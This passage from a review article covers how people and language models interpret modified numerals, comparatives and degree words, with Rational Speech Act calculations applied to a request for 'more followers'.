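A speaker may have another reason to use a particular number. If a quiz asks for a settlement with more than 1,000 inhabitants, "London has more than 1,000 inhabitants" is a good answer because it repeats the number in the question. "London has more than 7,000 inhabitants" would still be strange. Cummins and colleagues therefore predicted that the upper bound would weaken when someone had already mentioned the number.

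In the first test of this, 45 people each read 16 short dialogues. Rounder numbers again produced wider ranges. Mentioning the number beforehand widened the ranges for "fewer than", but for "more than" the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants had seen both kinds of dialogue, which might have blurred the contrast.

The researchers then gave 400 people one dialogue each. In it, a salesperson offers a CD storage unit and asks how many CDs the customer owns. The customer answers "more than 60" or "fewer than 60". In one version, the salesperson has just said that the unit holds 60 CDs. For "more than 60", this remark raised the median upper end of the range people gave from 80 to 100, and their median best guess from 70 to 80. Both differences were statistically significant.

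This makes sense, because a customer who knows that the unit holds 60 CDs says "more than 60" to explain that it is too small, and a customer with 150 CDs could say the same thing. But most people still chose a round number as the upper bound, and 100 was by far the most common.

Numbers such as 93 raise the same issue even when they haven't been mentioned earlier. "More than 93 people attended the meeting" sounds odd unless 93 matters, perhaps because the meeting needed that many people to take a vote. Likewise, someone might predict that a party will win fewer than 326 seats in the House of Commons because a majority requires 326.

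In *Numerical expressions, implicatures and imagined prior context*, Cummins (2014) investigated whether readers imagine such reasons for themselves. Thirty-one people read 12 sentences from a large collection of British texts, shown without their context and some with the numbers changed. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely the true number was to be below a certain limit, such as 80 for "more than 70", and how likely the writer was to have used the number because it was important. Sentences rated higher for importance tended to be rated lower for the limit (a correlation of −0.67).

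Small numbers showed this most clearly. For phrases such as "more than two", the average rating for the upper bound was 2.02, compared with 3.46 for round numbers from 60 to 90. Readers were also more likely to think the small numbers were important, though the study can't show that one judgement caused the other. An unusual number doesn't seem to weaken the upper bound by itself, since numbers such as 77 and 93 had an average rating of 3.63, slightly higher than the round ones. The strength of the upper bound seems to depend on whether the reader thinks the speaker had a special reason to mention the number.

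### What people already expect

Someone who hears that this summer was "exceptionally hot" can estimate the temperature from what they know about ordinary and record summers. Hesse and Benz (2020), in *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals*, studied how people make estimates when they have less of this knowledge. Their experiments, with 1,270 American English speakers, cast doubt on the role of roundness.

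*Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) describes Hesse and Benz's experiments in detail. Hesse and Benz first found four topics on which people have no firm expectations: signatures on a petition, the audience at a concert, votes in an election and spectators at a sporting event. They then tested "more than" with many more numbers than Cummins and colleagues had used. For numbers from 20 to 200, the median best guess was about 10 higher than the number in the sentence, however round that number was. For numbers in the thousands it was about 100 higher, and for tens of thousands about 1,000 higher.

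People also tended to cap their guesses at the next conspicuously round number. They guessed up to 150 for "more than 120", "more than 130" and "more than 140", so the range shrank as the stated number approached 150.

This suggests another explanation for the highway results. The number 93 is the least round of the three, but it is also only seven below 100, so its narrow range may be due to its closeness to 100 rather than its lack of roundness. With only three numbers, Cummins and colleagues couldn't easily separate these explanations. The alternative is largely consistent with their central idea, that readers look for a rounder number the speaker could have used, but it weakens the evidence for their prediction that a rounder starting number gives a wider range.

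Hesse and Benz think the distances grow because of the approximate number system, the rough sense of quantity people use when they aren't counting. It distinguishes quantities by their ratio, so a difference of 10 is easy to notice between 20 and 30 but not between 5,000 and 5,010.

Carcassi and Szymanik instead attribute the growth to what people know about the world. If you learn that someone is taller than 160 cm, you might expect them to be about 20 cm taller than that, but someone taller than 200 cm is probably only a few centimetres over. Income is different. Someone who earns more than €20,000 may earn a few thousand more, while someone who earns more than 20 million probably earns at least a few million more. The relevant quantity is the mean excess,

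e(x) = E(X − x | X > x),

the average amount by which X exceeds x, given that it does exceed it. As x rises, the mean excess falls for height but rises for income. Carcassi and Szymanik argue that petitions and audiences are like income. If so, guesses should move further from the stated number as it grows, with no need for the approximate number system.

Listeners combine this knowledge with many small implicatures. A listener considering whether "more than 100" could describe 180 people can note that the speaker also did not say "more than 110", "more than 120" and so on. Each omission is only slight evidence against 180, but there are many of them, so higher numbers become gradually less probable, without a sharp upper limit.

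Carcassi and Szymanik's probabilistic model reproduces the main patterns for small and large numbers with the same settings, although some people guessed higher than it predicts, for example after "more than 1,400". They leave a statistical comparison with Hesse and Benz's explanation to future work. Either explanation might be right about petitions, but only the explanation based on world knowledge predicts that people treat heights differently from incomes.

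### Where the upper bound of a goal comes from

These experiments tested what people conclude about the facts from a statement, so applying the results to requests is an inference. Suppose the owner had said "Get us more than 1,240 followers". Hesse and Benz's results suggest that someone who read that an account had "more than 1,240 followers" might guess that it had about 1,340, and at most 1,500. But it would be strange for the intern to conclude that the owner doesn't want 1,600.

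The owner has an obvious reason to mention 1,240, since the account has that many followers. Like the customer with the CDs, the owner is using a number the situation already supplied. "More than 1,300" wasn't a more informative way to describe the same starting point, so the intern can't learn much from its absence. In the original request, the owner gave no number. Even a clear upper bound would normally allow the intern to stop there without requiring it.

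So number words alone probably give only a weak upper bound when the baseline is the current state of things, as it is in most goals. They should give a stronger one when the speaker has chosen the number. "Get us past 1,500" suggests that the owner doesn't need 2,000, unless 1,500 matters for another reason, such as a sponsor's minimum. A choice from a menu would give a stronger bound still. If an agency offers campaigns for "100+", "500+" and "1,000+" new followers, an owner's order for the first tells us a lot about how much growth they want to pay for.

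Otherwise the intern has to rely on what they know about the owner's purposes and budget. Suppose advertisements bring in the first 300 followers for £1 each, and every follower after that costs £5. If a new follower is worth about £2 to the owner, the intern should stop at around 1,540. If the price stays at £1 instead, the intern should continue well past 1,540, even though the owner's request is the same.

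In this example the owner objects to the cost, not to having too many followers. Similarly, hardly anyone minds if a program is too fast, but they may mind if the programmer spent three weeks speeding it up or made it impossible for anyone else to maintain. Some goals also have a limit on the result itself. A person who asks for a warmer office doesn't want it to reach 35°C, even if the heating is free. The listener can infer this limit from knowing what temperatures people find comfortable, not from the word "warmer".

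An intern who doesn't know the owner's limits can at least use the permission to stop. Once the gain is clearly worthwhile, the intern can report it and ask whether to continue. Asking loses a little time if the owner wants more followers, but the intern can't recover money already spent.

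## Calculating the intended amount from what the speaker could have said

An intern told to "get more followers" can estimate how many the owner wants from what owners usually want and from what this owner could have said instead, such as "a few more" or "far more". In the Rational Speech Act model, a listener combines both kinds of information to work out the probability of each meaning, using a model of how a speaker chooses among utterances. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012, and linguists and psychologists have since applied it to vagueness, figurative language and many kinds of implicature.

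### Three equations

Let s be what the speaker wants to convey, here the size of the gain the owner wants, and let u be an utterance. The prior, P(s), is how probable the listener thought each gain was before the owner spoke. The model then has three parts:

literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true of s, and 0 if it isn't

speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) × P(s)

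The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each option is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total of those values across all options.

The literal listener is an imaginary person who knows what the words mean but nothing about conversation. This listener rules out the gains that the words exclude and otherwise keeps their earlier beliefs. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right gain and that take little effort to say. This effort is the cost, C(u). The parameter α measures how rational the speaker is. At α = 0 the speaker picks utterances at random, and as α rises the speaker picks the best one more reliably. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the gain from the utterance, considering how likely an owner who wanted each possible gain would have been to choose those words.

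The second line incorporates much of Grice's theory. Its first term rewards informative utterances, in line with the maxim of quantity, and its cost term penalizes long-winded ones, in line with the maxim of manner. The speaker never uses a false utterance, because the literal listener would then assign zero probability to the right gain.

### The follower request in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the owner wants a small, moderate or large gain, and the intern, who knows a little about the business, assigns these probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The owner can say "more", which fits all three, "a few more", which fits only a small gain, or "far more", which fits only a large one. All three phrases take the same effort to say, and α is 1.

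"More" rules nothing out, so a literal listener who hears it still assigns the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. "A few more" would make the same listener certain of a small gain, and "far more" certain of a large one.

An owner who wants a small gain therefore chooses between "more", which scores 0.1, and "a few more", which scores 1, and says "more" with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. An owner who wants a large gain says "more" with probability 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. An owner who wants a moderate gain always says "more", because no other available phrase is true.

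The intern multiplies these figures by the prior, which gives about 0.009, 0.6 and 0.069. Dividing by their total, 0.678, gives 0.01, 0.88 and 0.10.

Suppose the owner is about to launch a product nationwide, so the intern starts with 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 instead. The table shows both calculations.

| Gain wanted | Prior | Chance of saying "more" | After hearing "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
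| Moderate | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| *Before a national launch:* | | | |
| Small | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Both extremes become less probable each time, because an owner who wanted one of them could have used a better phrase. But the prior still determines which reading is most probable. Before the launch, the probability that the owner meant a large gain falls from 0.70 to 0.53 because "far" is missing, but a large gain is still the most probable reading.

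The launch result is close enough to depend on the settings. If α is 2 instead of 1, the moderate gain becomes more probable than the large one, at 0.52 to 0.48. If α stays at 1 but the two longer phrases each carry a penalty 1 higher than that of "more", the large gain rises to 0.64, since an owner who wants it now has a reason to leave out "far". With the first prior, the moderate gain stays well ahead under either change.

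### Inferring the threshold as well

The threshold for "far" in "far more" depends on context, like the thresholds for "tall" and "fast", but the example assumes that everyone knows it. *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter on these models, points out that semanticists generally say context fixes such thresholds but don't explain how.

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman suggested a mechanism in 2013 and developed it in a 2017 paper. In their extension of the model, the listener infers the threshold and the degree together. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, set out the central equation, which for a height x and a threshold θ is

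L1(x, θ | "tall") ∝ S1("tall" | x, θ) × P(x) × P(θ).

Before hearing the word, the listener considers every threshold equally likely. In the simplest version, the speaker can either say "tall" or say nothing.

Very low and very high thresholds are both improbable. If 75 per cent of the garden poles in a shop counted as long, calling one long would tell the customer almost nothing, so a speaker would have little reason to say it. If only 1 per cent counted, the word would rarely be true of the pole in question.

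The equations show where the balance falls. Let T be the proportion of the comparison class that reaches the threshold. In the version with two options, the probability of a threshold after the listener hears "tall" is proportional to

T / (1 + e^(αC) × T^α).

The T in the numerator raises the probability of low thresholds, because they make "tall" true more often, and the T in the denominator raises that of high thresholds, because they make the word more informative. With α = 3 and a cost of 2, settings that Xiang and colleagues use, the most probable threshold is the one that about 11 per cent of the class reaches. That is about 184 cm if men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm.

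This sounds sensible, but it depends heavily on the cost of speaking. If the cost is 1, "tall" most probably begins at about 179 cm. If the cost is 0, it begins at about 169 cm, so most men count as tall. The listener concludes that the man's height is remarkable only because the speaker took some trouble to mention it. As Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, no theory fully predicts what the cost should be, so researchers choose the value that best fits their data.

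The same model can explain why "straight" behaves differently from "long". Many of the poles people come across are almost perfectly straight, so the prior peaks at the top of the scale and the threshold ends up there too. Kennedy's principle of Interpretive Economy also puts the threshold at the top, but because the scale has an end point. In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the threshold depends on how often people come across things near that end point.

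An intern asked to "get significantly more followers" could use this method. If the intern knows how much similar accounts usually grow, they can expect "significantly more" to mean at least an increase that only a minority of those accounts achieve. "More" alone has no threshold to infer, but because speaking takes effort, the speaker is unlikely to be asking for a pointlessly small gain.

### "Warm" in winter

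A day at 10°C isn't warm, unless it is winter. Someone who hears "It's warm outside" in January therefore has to work out whether the speaker means warm for the time of year or warm compared with the whole year. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, let the listener infer the comparison class c in the same way as the degree:

L1(x, c | "tall", k) ∝ P(c | k) × P(x | k) × S1("tall" | x, c).

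Here k is what the listener already knows about the thing described, for example that a man plays basketball. If a speaker calls him tall, the model favours "tall for a person". Most basketball players are tall by that standard, so the speaker would very probably have called him tall, but few are tall for basketball players. If the speaker calls him short, the model favours "short for a basketball player", because he is unlikely to be short for a person. For a jockey, the model favours "short for a person" and "tall for a jockey".

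A listener who only combined the literal meaning with background statistics would get this backwards. Tall people are more common among basketball players than among people in general, so this listener would choose basketball players. The two models therefore make opposite predictions, so comparing them is a good test of whether people take the speaker's choice of words into account.

Tessler and Goodman recruited 837 people online and asked them to rephrase statements so that the comparison class was explicit. The materials covered 15 pairs of adjectives, such as "warm" and "cold", and 90 sets of three categories, such as summer, autumn and winter, or a sauna, a shopping mall and an ice rink. Participants wrote their own answers. They tended to infer the class that would make the observation remarkable enough to mention, as the pragmatic model predicts.

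Participants also favoured words that are common in everyday speech and categories at the level people normally use, such as "dog" instead of "poodle" or "animal". These preferences have little to do with how informative the speaker was being. A programmer told to "make the page fast" will probably think of web pages in general, although the shopkeeper may have meant "fast for a page with 200 photographs".

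### Longer words and higher prices

Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, apply the model to words such as "very", "extremely" and "phenomenally". They deliberately start from the extreme assumption that these words add nothing to the literal meaning. "Expensive", "very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive" all mean that the price is above some threshold, but the listener infers a separate threshold for each phrase. The phrases differ only in utterance cost.

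In a simulation that set the effort of saying different phrases at 1, 5 and 10, the phrases that took more effort came to mean higher prices. A speaker who takes the trouble to say "phenomenally" must have had a reason not to use the easier phrase, and an unusually high price is a good reason.

To test this, Bennett and Goodman asked 30 participants, one of whom they later excluded, to guess the price of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker that someone had described as expensive. Each participant saw every item with 40 different intensifiers. The researchers measured the effort of using each intensifier by its number of syllables and its rarity. "Very" occurs about 293 million times in the collection of web text they used, while "surpassingly" occurs about 11,000 times.

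People guessed higher prices when words were longer or rarer. In the fitted model, an extra syllable raised the guess by about 9 per cent, and a tenfold drop in the word's frequency raised it by about 13 per cent, when the other measure was at its average. In a second experiment, people ranked phrases with several other adjectives, and longer and rarer words again tended to be stronger.

The effect is reliable but small. Length and rarity together accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the guesses. The figure rises to 72 per cent when the analysis includes differences between participants and between objects, which isn't surprising, since people disagree about prices and laptops cost more than coffee makers.

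The experiment also can't show that listeners work out a word's strength from the effort it takes to produce. English speakers may instead have learned that "phenomenally" is stronger than "quite". Bennett and Goodman think it highly likely that some intensifiers have further meaning of their own.

For goals, the result suggests that an owner who asks for "phenomenally more followers" wants a bigger gain than one who asks for "very many more", even if neither could say what the difference is. It also fits the idea that "more", a short and ordinary phrase, suggests an ordinary gain.

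### A rival that starts with the speaker

In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the listener works out a new threshold each time someone says "tall". Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke propose a more speaker-oriented model in *Gradable adjectives, vagueness, and optimal language use* (2014). On their view, a community settles over time on thresholds that help people communicate, and speakers already know roughly what these are before a conversation begins.

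Their model scores each threshold by how well it would work in the long run:

U(θ) = ES(θ) − c × P(x ≥ θ).

ES(θ) is the average chance that a listener picks out the right degree if speakers use the adjective for everything at or above θ and say nothing otherwise. The second term subtracts a penalty for using the word, c, multiplied by how often speakers would use it. Thresholds with higher scores are more probable, though the model leaves some uncertainty about which one applies. The listener then has to infer only the degree.

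Xiang and colleagues tested both models with pictures of everyday objects and geometric shapes. Each set had five pictures that differed in one respect, such as five candles of different heights. To obtain the priors, they asked 97 people which picture in each set was "the most likely". Another 116 people marked the pictures that a sentence such as "It is tall" described appropriately. A further 135 read that a speaker had seen an object, such as a candle, and that it was tall, then guessed which of the five pictures showed it.

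The table shows R², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that each model's predictions account for.

| What the model predicts | Lassiter and Goodman | Qing and Franke |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed degree, all adjectives | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Truth of the sentence, all adjectives | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Truth, words such as "tall" | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Truth, words such as "straight" | 0.57 | 0.83 |
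| Truth, words such as "bent" | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Both models predict what people learn from a sentence better than they predict whether people consider it true. When the researchers inferred the thresholds from the truth judgements, those for "straight" were mostly at the top of the scale and those for "bent" were just above the bottom, much as Kennedy's semantic theory predicts. Probabilistic reasoning about speakers may therefore need to build on conventional thresholds instead of replacing them.

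The two models have similar overall scores, but the difference between them matters to a new intern. An experienced marketer already has a good idea of what "significant growth" means in the trade if Qing and Franke are right, whereas Lassiter and Goodman's model implies that the intern has to work it out from what similar accounts achieve. People could plausibly do both, relying on convention for phrases they hear every week and on inference for unfamiliar ones.

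### Where the prior comes from

The launch example showed how much depends on the prior, but priors are hard to measure. Xiang and colleagues tried two methods. Asking people to pick a single picture produced clear differences between kinds of adjective, but asking them to rate how likely each picture was on a slider produced almost the same prior for every kind. The researchers kept the first method because its results made more sense, and they leave open why the second one failed.

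That choice is reasonable, but it makes the good fit depend partly on the wording of a question. An intern who asks colleagues what owners usually want could also reach a conclusion that depends partly on how the question is worded. If their answers suggest that small, moderate and large gains are equally likely, an intern who hears "more" gives the moderate gain a probability of 0.67. If their answers suggest the prior from the launch example, the intern finds the large gain most likely.

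A defender of the model can reply that listeners behave this way too. An intern who has worked for ambitious start-ups will interpret "more" differently from one who has worked for village bakeries. The model makes this dependence on experience explicit, but it can't establish whether either intern's experience applies to the current owner.

### Which alternatives the speaker considered

The list of alternatives is a bigger problem. In the worked example, "more" was the only phrase available to an owner who wanted a moderate gain. Suppose the owner could also have said "a few hundred more", which fits only a moderate gain and takes no more effort to say than the other phrases. With the launch prior, the probabilities after hearing "more" then become 0.01, 0.15 and 0.85.

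The probability of the large gain has now *risen* from 0.70 to 0.85, although the owner still didn't say "far more". Each of the three gains now has its own phrase, so an owner would usually be more specific. An owner is most likely to say just "more" when the listener already expects the right gain, so hearing "more" strengthens whichever expectation was strongest.

This is a serious problem for deriving moderation from the word "more". Extreme amounts become less likely only if moderate amounts have no convenient phrase of their own. That assumption has some support, since "a few hundred more" takes longer to say and requires the owner to have thought about numbers. The more effort the phrase takes, the less often owners use it, and the closer the result comes to the original one. But nobody has measured this effort for requests, and listeners clearly don't consider every possible alternative,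 as Krifka's example of the fruit and the apple showed.

Researchers usually write the list of alternatives by hand. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, use language models to produce it instead. Their framework, SAGE, uses separate prompts to have a language model propose alternative phrases or interpretations and evaluate them, for example by judging whether a phrase is true or how complicated it is. Ordinary program code then carries out the steps of the reasoning.

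One of their three studies concerns sentences like "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The roundabout wording suggests that something about the death was unusual, since the speaker could have said "killed". For each of two situations, one typical and one unusual, the language model generates three ways to describe it. If any of these is simpler than what the speaker said, the program rules that situation out. It then chooses the more likely of the situations that remain.

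Across 15 short stories, this procedure selected the unusual situation about 80 per cent of the time when the wording was roundabout. GPT-3.5, the language model that carried out the procedure's individual steps, almost never did so when the researchers asked it directly for the answer. When the wording was plain, asking directly gave the right answer nearly every time, while the procedure was right only about 80 per cent of the time.

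Another study compares the framework's answers with people's. In one story, someone asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and Betsy replies, "Alex sang a song". Most readers are expected to conclude that the performance was dull. The program checks which of Grice's maxims the reply seems to break, prompts the language model to suggest what the speaker might have meant, and matches the suggestions to four possible answers. The researchers tested the program on 120 combinations of story and reply, which they also gave to 285 people, and on 20 stories from an earlier study.

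On average across three language models, the procedure identified the intended meaning more often than asking a single question did, and its answers were closer to the distribution of people's answers. The improvement came from the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o, a single question matched people's answers about as well as the procedure did. All three models are well behind current ones, so the procedure may improve accuracy little or not at all today. Its lasting advantage is that researchers can inspect and replace each step.

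They found that the language models were better at proposing interpretations than at evaluating. People rated the models' interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written. But when GPT-3.5 was asked which maxims a reply had broken, it named nearly all of them, whereas people were much more hesitant to call a maxim broken. The version that left out the maxims still did better than asking a single question.

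For the follower request, a language model could probably list the phrases an owner might have used, such as "a few more", "loads more" or "get us to 2,000". The Rational Speech Act equations also require knowing which gains each phrase fits, how much effort it takes to say and how likely each gain was before the request. The evaluators, the less reliable half of the framework, would have to supply this information, and the three studies included no requests for an unstated amount. Another approach is to have a language model estimate the threshold directly, as *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) did for "strong".

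### From facts to wishes

In all these experiments, people heard a statement and inferred a fact, such as the price of a watch, whereas the intern has to infer a wish. The equations have the same form, but their terms mean different things.

The prior now has to describe what owners want, not what usually happens. If similar accounts gain 40 followers a month, 40 is a good guess for someone who reads that an account "has more followers than last month", but a poor one for an intern whose boss has asked for more followers, since the account would have gained those 40 anyway. Records of how fast accounts grow are easier to find than records of how much growth their owners hoped for.

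The model also assumes that the speaker knows what they want to convey. Someone who describes a watch as expensive has usually seen the price, but an owner who asks for more followers may never have thought about a number, in which case the intern can't infer one from the owner's choice of words. The intern would do better to let s stand for the owner's purpose, such as satisfying a sponsor or filling a new shop, and then work out how many followers that purpose requires.

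A request also differs from a statement in that the speaker wants the listener to do the right thing rather than believe the right thing. If the intern has only one advertising campaign available, "more" and "far more" will have the same result, so an owner who knows this has no reason to add "far". The absence of "far" is evidence about the intended amount only if the owner expected the word to change what the intern did.

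Finally, the most probable wish isn't always the best one to act on. In the launch example, the intern calculates a probability of 0.46 that the owner wants a moderate gain and 0.53 that the owner wants a large one. Suppose running a moderate campaign when the owner wanted a large one costs £100 in delay, while running a large campaign when the owner wanted a moderate one wastes £1,000. The expected loss is about £53 for the moderate campaign and £460 for the large one, so the intern should begin with the moderate campaign even though the owner probably wants a large one.

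## Whether language models grasp degree words and implicatures

Interpreting a request such as "get more followers" requires knowing what "more" entails, how much counts as "many" or "significantly" more, and what speakers imply without saying. Researchers have tested language models on all three, usually by giving a model a statement and asking what follows from it. Few of the tests contain a comparative and none contains a request for an unstated amount, so most of the results apply to the follower request only by analogy.

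### What follows from "heavier than"

The literal meaning of "Taro is heavier than Hanako" doesn't settle whether Taro is heavy, because the comparative has no threshold. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) tested language models on questions like this in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* They wrote templates for Japanese comparative sentences and filled them with different names, adjectives and numbers to make 4,304 problems. For each one, a model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

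The tests covered GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1 and Swallow, which is Llama with extra training on Japanese text. GPT-4o did best, larger models did better than smaller ones, and Swallow did better than Llama. Each question was worded in nine ways, and every model's accuracy varied with the wording, in some cases by a lot.

Models often concluded that Taro is heavy. Mikami and colleagues suspect that the models use a shortcut, accepting a conclusion because it shares most of its words with the premise. But people also make this inference fairly often, and the students in Brasoveanu and Rett's experiment accepted it more readily for the first person in a comparison than for the second. Asking the models about Hanako would help separate the two explanations, because "Hanako is heavy" shares as many words with the premise as "Taro is heavy" does.

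This habit, whatever its source, could lead an assistant to misread "make the code faster" as a requirement that the code end up fast. The assistant might then report failure after an improvement that would have satisfied the programmer's manager.

Models also had trouble with a Japanese sentence meaning "Taro is about as heavy as Jiro." Taro could still be slightly heavier, so "Taro is heavier than Jiro" neither follows from the sentence nor contradicts it. The models tended to label it a contradiction, as if "about as heavy" meant exactly as heavy.

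The worst results involved features that English lacks. In a sentence like "Taro is heavier than Hanako", one Japanese word for "than", *izyoo-ni*, presupposes that Hanako is heavy too. GPT-4o got only 4.9 per cent of such problems right, even after seeing a solved example from the same template. Accuracy rose to 23 per cent when the researchers added logical translations to the example and told the model to write its own. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scored zero on sentences like "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo", which in Japanese does not specify which of the two Taro outweighs. Logical translations raised this to 14.8 per cent. Most of Llama's translations were correct, but it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

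In *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (2025), the same researchers tested their program, which translates sentences into logic and searches for a proof. It was more accurate at this narrow task than several language models when tested on an existing set of Japanese problems. Both comparisons used models that are now old, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

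Of the tests in which models judge meaning, entailment tests bear most directly on "more". They show whether a model can distinguish "more" from "many", but not whether it can tell that one extra follower is too few for someone who wants "more followers".

### Which is bigger, and by how much

To check whether an account has more followers than before, an assistant only has to compare two numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports experiments with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a language model's internal states. In the language models' higher layers, one kind of probe correctly identified the larger of two numbers more than 95 per cent of the time.

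Another kind estimated the size of each number separately. Comparisons based on these estimates became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and were no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15 per cent. An assistant relying on these estimates couldn't tell 1,241 followers from 1,240. It could still compare the digits or run a line of code, so the imprecision is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

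*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) describes a similar gap in what models know about political parties. Researchers asked seven models about Japanese and South Korean parties whose positions the Manifesto Project had coded. When the models ranked four parties, they scored two and a half times as well as they would have by always giving the best single answer. When they placed one party on the same scale, they scored worse than that baseline. Given the coded values, they placed the parties almost perfectly, so they understood the scale but hadn't known the numbers.

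This may be because people write comparisons much more often than measurements. If so, a model might learn that "far more followers" means a bigger gain than "a few more" without learning how many followers either phrase suggests. But this is only an analogy, since the party experiment tested knowledge of facts, not word meanings.

### Thresholds for "strong" and "many"

In the best-known test of thresholds, Lipkin and colleagues (2023) studied how code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, interprets the word "strong". They gave it a short program describing a game of tug-of-war, in which players have an average strength of 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The model then had to translate "Jack is strong" into a line of code stating that Jack's strength is above some number. The researchers compared the probability the model gave to each number from 0 to 100, in steps of ten,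 with the thresholds that people chose with a slider.

For "strong", the model put most of its probability on numbers above 50. For "very strong" the probability shifted higher, and for "at least average strength" it was centred on 50. The model's answers were significantly similar to people's for every description of Jack's strength that contained no negation. One setting was tuned to the human answers, but it only changes how sharply the probabilities peak and can't move the peak to another number.

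In another experiment, the program described beginner, intermediate and professional leagues with average strengths of 30, 50 and 70. The model adjusted its threshold to the league, even when the sentence described Jack only as "someone new to the game". Its answers resembled people's for 17 of 18 sentences. The model did much worse with "weak", setting thresholds too high, and was unreliable with phrases such as "not strong".

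This was impressive for its time because nobody had programmed the language model with the equations of the Rational Speech Act model. However, the researchers had given it the average and spread of players' strengths, whereas an assistant asked for "significantly more followers" would usually have to find out for itself how much similar accounts grow.

More recent work suggests that models and people can still differ about the range of amounts a word covers. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models that can process images use quantity words such as "many". The middle half of responses for "many" ran from 40 to 80 per cent for people and from 30 to 50 per cent for models that reason before answering. These models put the quantity words in roughly the same order as people, but models that answer at once did not.

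Threshold tests are relevant to goals such as "make it fast", "get many followers" and "get significantly more followers". A model could score perfectly on these tests and still fail to infer how large a gain someone wants when they say only "more".

### Numbers for "possible" and "unlikely"

People who say that rain is "likely" don't give a probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones, to turn 11 such words into probabilities from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times for each word, and the paper compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

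On average, the models' numbers were close to people's, and the models ranked the words in the same order. Models and people agreed almost completely about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. People also disagree among themselves about this word, with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about even odds.

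The models tended to give higher numbers than people did, except for the three words on which they agreed. The models' numbers for opposites were also closer to exact complements, which would add up to 100. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but also made them differ more from one another. It sometimes caused strange mistakes. In one answer, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1 per cent because it was estimating how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

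Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model used the words coherently. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked the model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would be off by about 25 points, and four models did worse: GPT-5.4 nano, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

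These results are encouraging for frontier models, but they concern words that have a fixed scale and don't depend on a baseline. "More likely" is harder because it could describe a rise from 10 to 15 per cent or from 40 to 90, as Petridis and colleagues point out. They leave such comparatives to future work. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) does cover words that modify an increase, but its experiment is about the amounts a model selects when it acts.

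### "Good" but not "excellent"

To infer that an owner who said "more" doesn't need the maximum, a listener has to consider what else the owner could have said. Tests of scalar implicature examine this skill with word pairs such as "some" and "all" or "good" and "excellent". People draw the inference more often for some pairs than for others, which linguists call scalar diversity. For example, people readily conclude "not all" from "some", but are less inclined to conclude that coffee isn't hot when someone calls it warm.

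Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families on 60 word pairs, each in 100 sentences. Cho measured, for example, whether a model assigned a higher probability to "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". Cho also asked the model directly which conclusion it could draw, wording the question three ways.

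The two methods gave very different results. Under the first, the Qwen2 models rarely preferred "not excellent". Under the second, which asked them directly to choose between the two conclusions, they often picked "not excellent" almost every time. Across the models, scores from the two methods were only weakly correlated, typically at about 0.10 to 0.25.

The first method may partly explain a gap like this. Someone who has written that a movie is good may well go on to write that it is excellent, so the probability of the next sentence doesn't measure only what the first one conveys.

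High scores on direct questions can also be misleading. Cho scored the inference as correct for every word pair, as with "not excellent", but people make some of these inferences only occasionally. A model that always makes them is therefore less like a person than one that sometimes doesn't. Only some combinations of model and question produced the gradual differences between word pairs that people show.

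The largest model in Cho's tests had seven billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of the question's wording is a more lasting problem, and it also appears in results for much larger models.

### Recognising and cancelling an implicature

If someone offers to help and a friend replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, the reply implicates that the person offering could help by buying them. The friend can cancel this implicature by adding that Cai must have done it by now.

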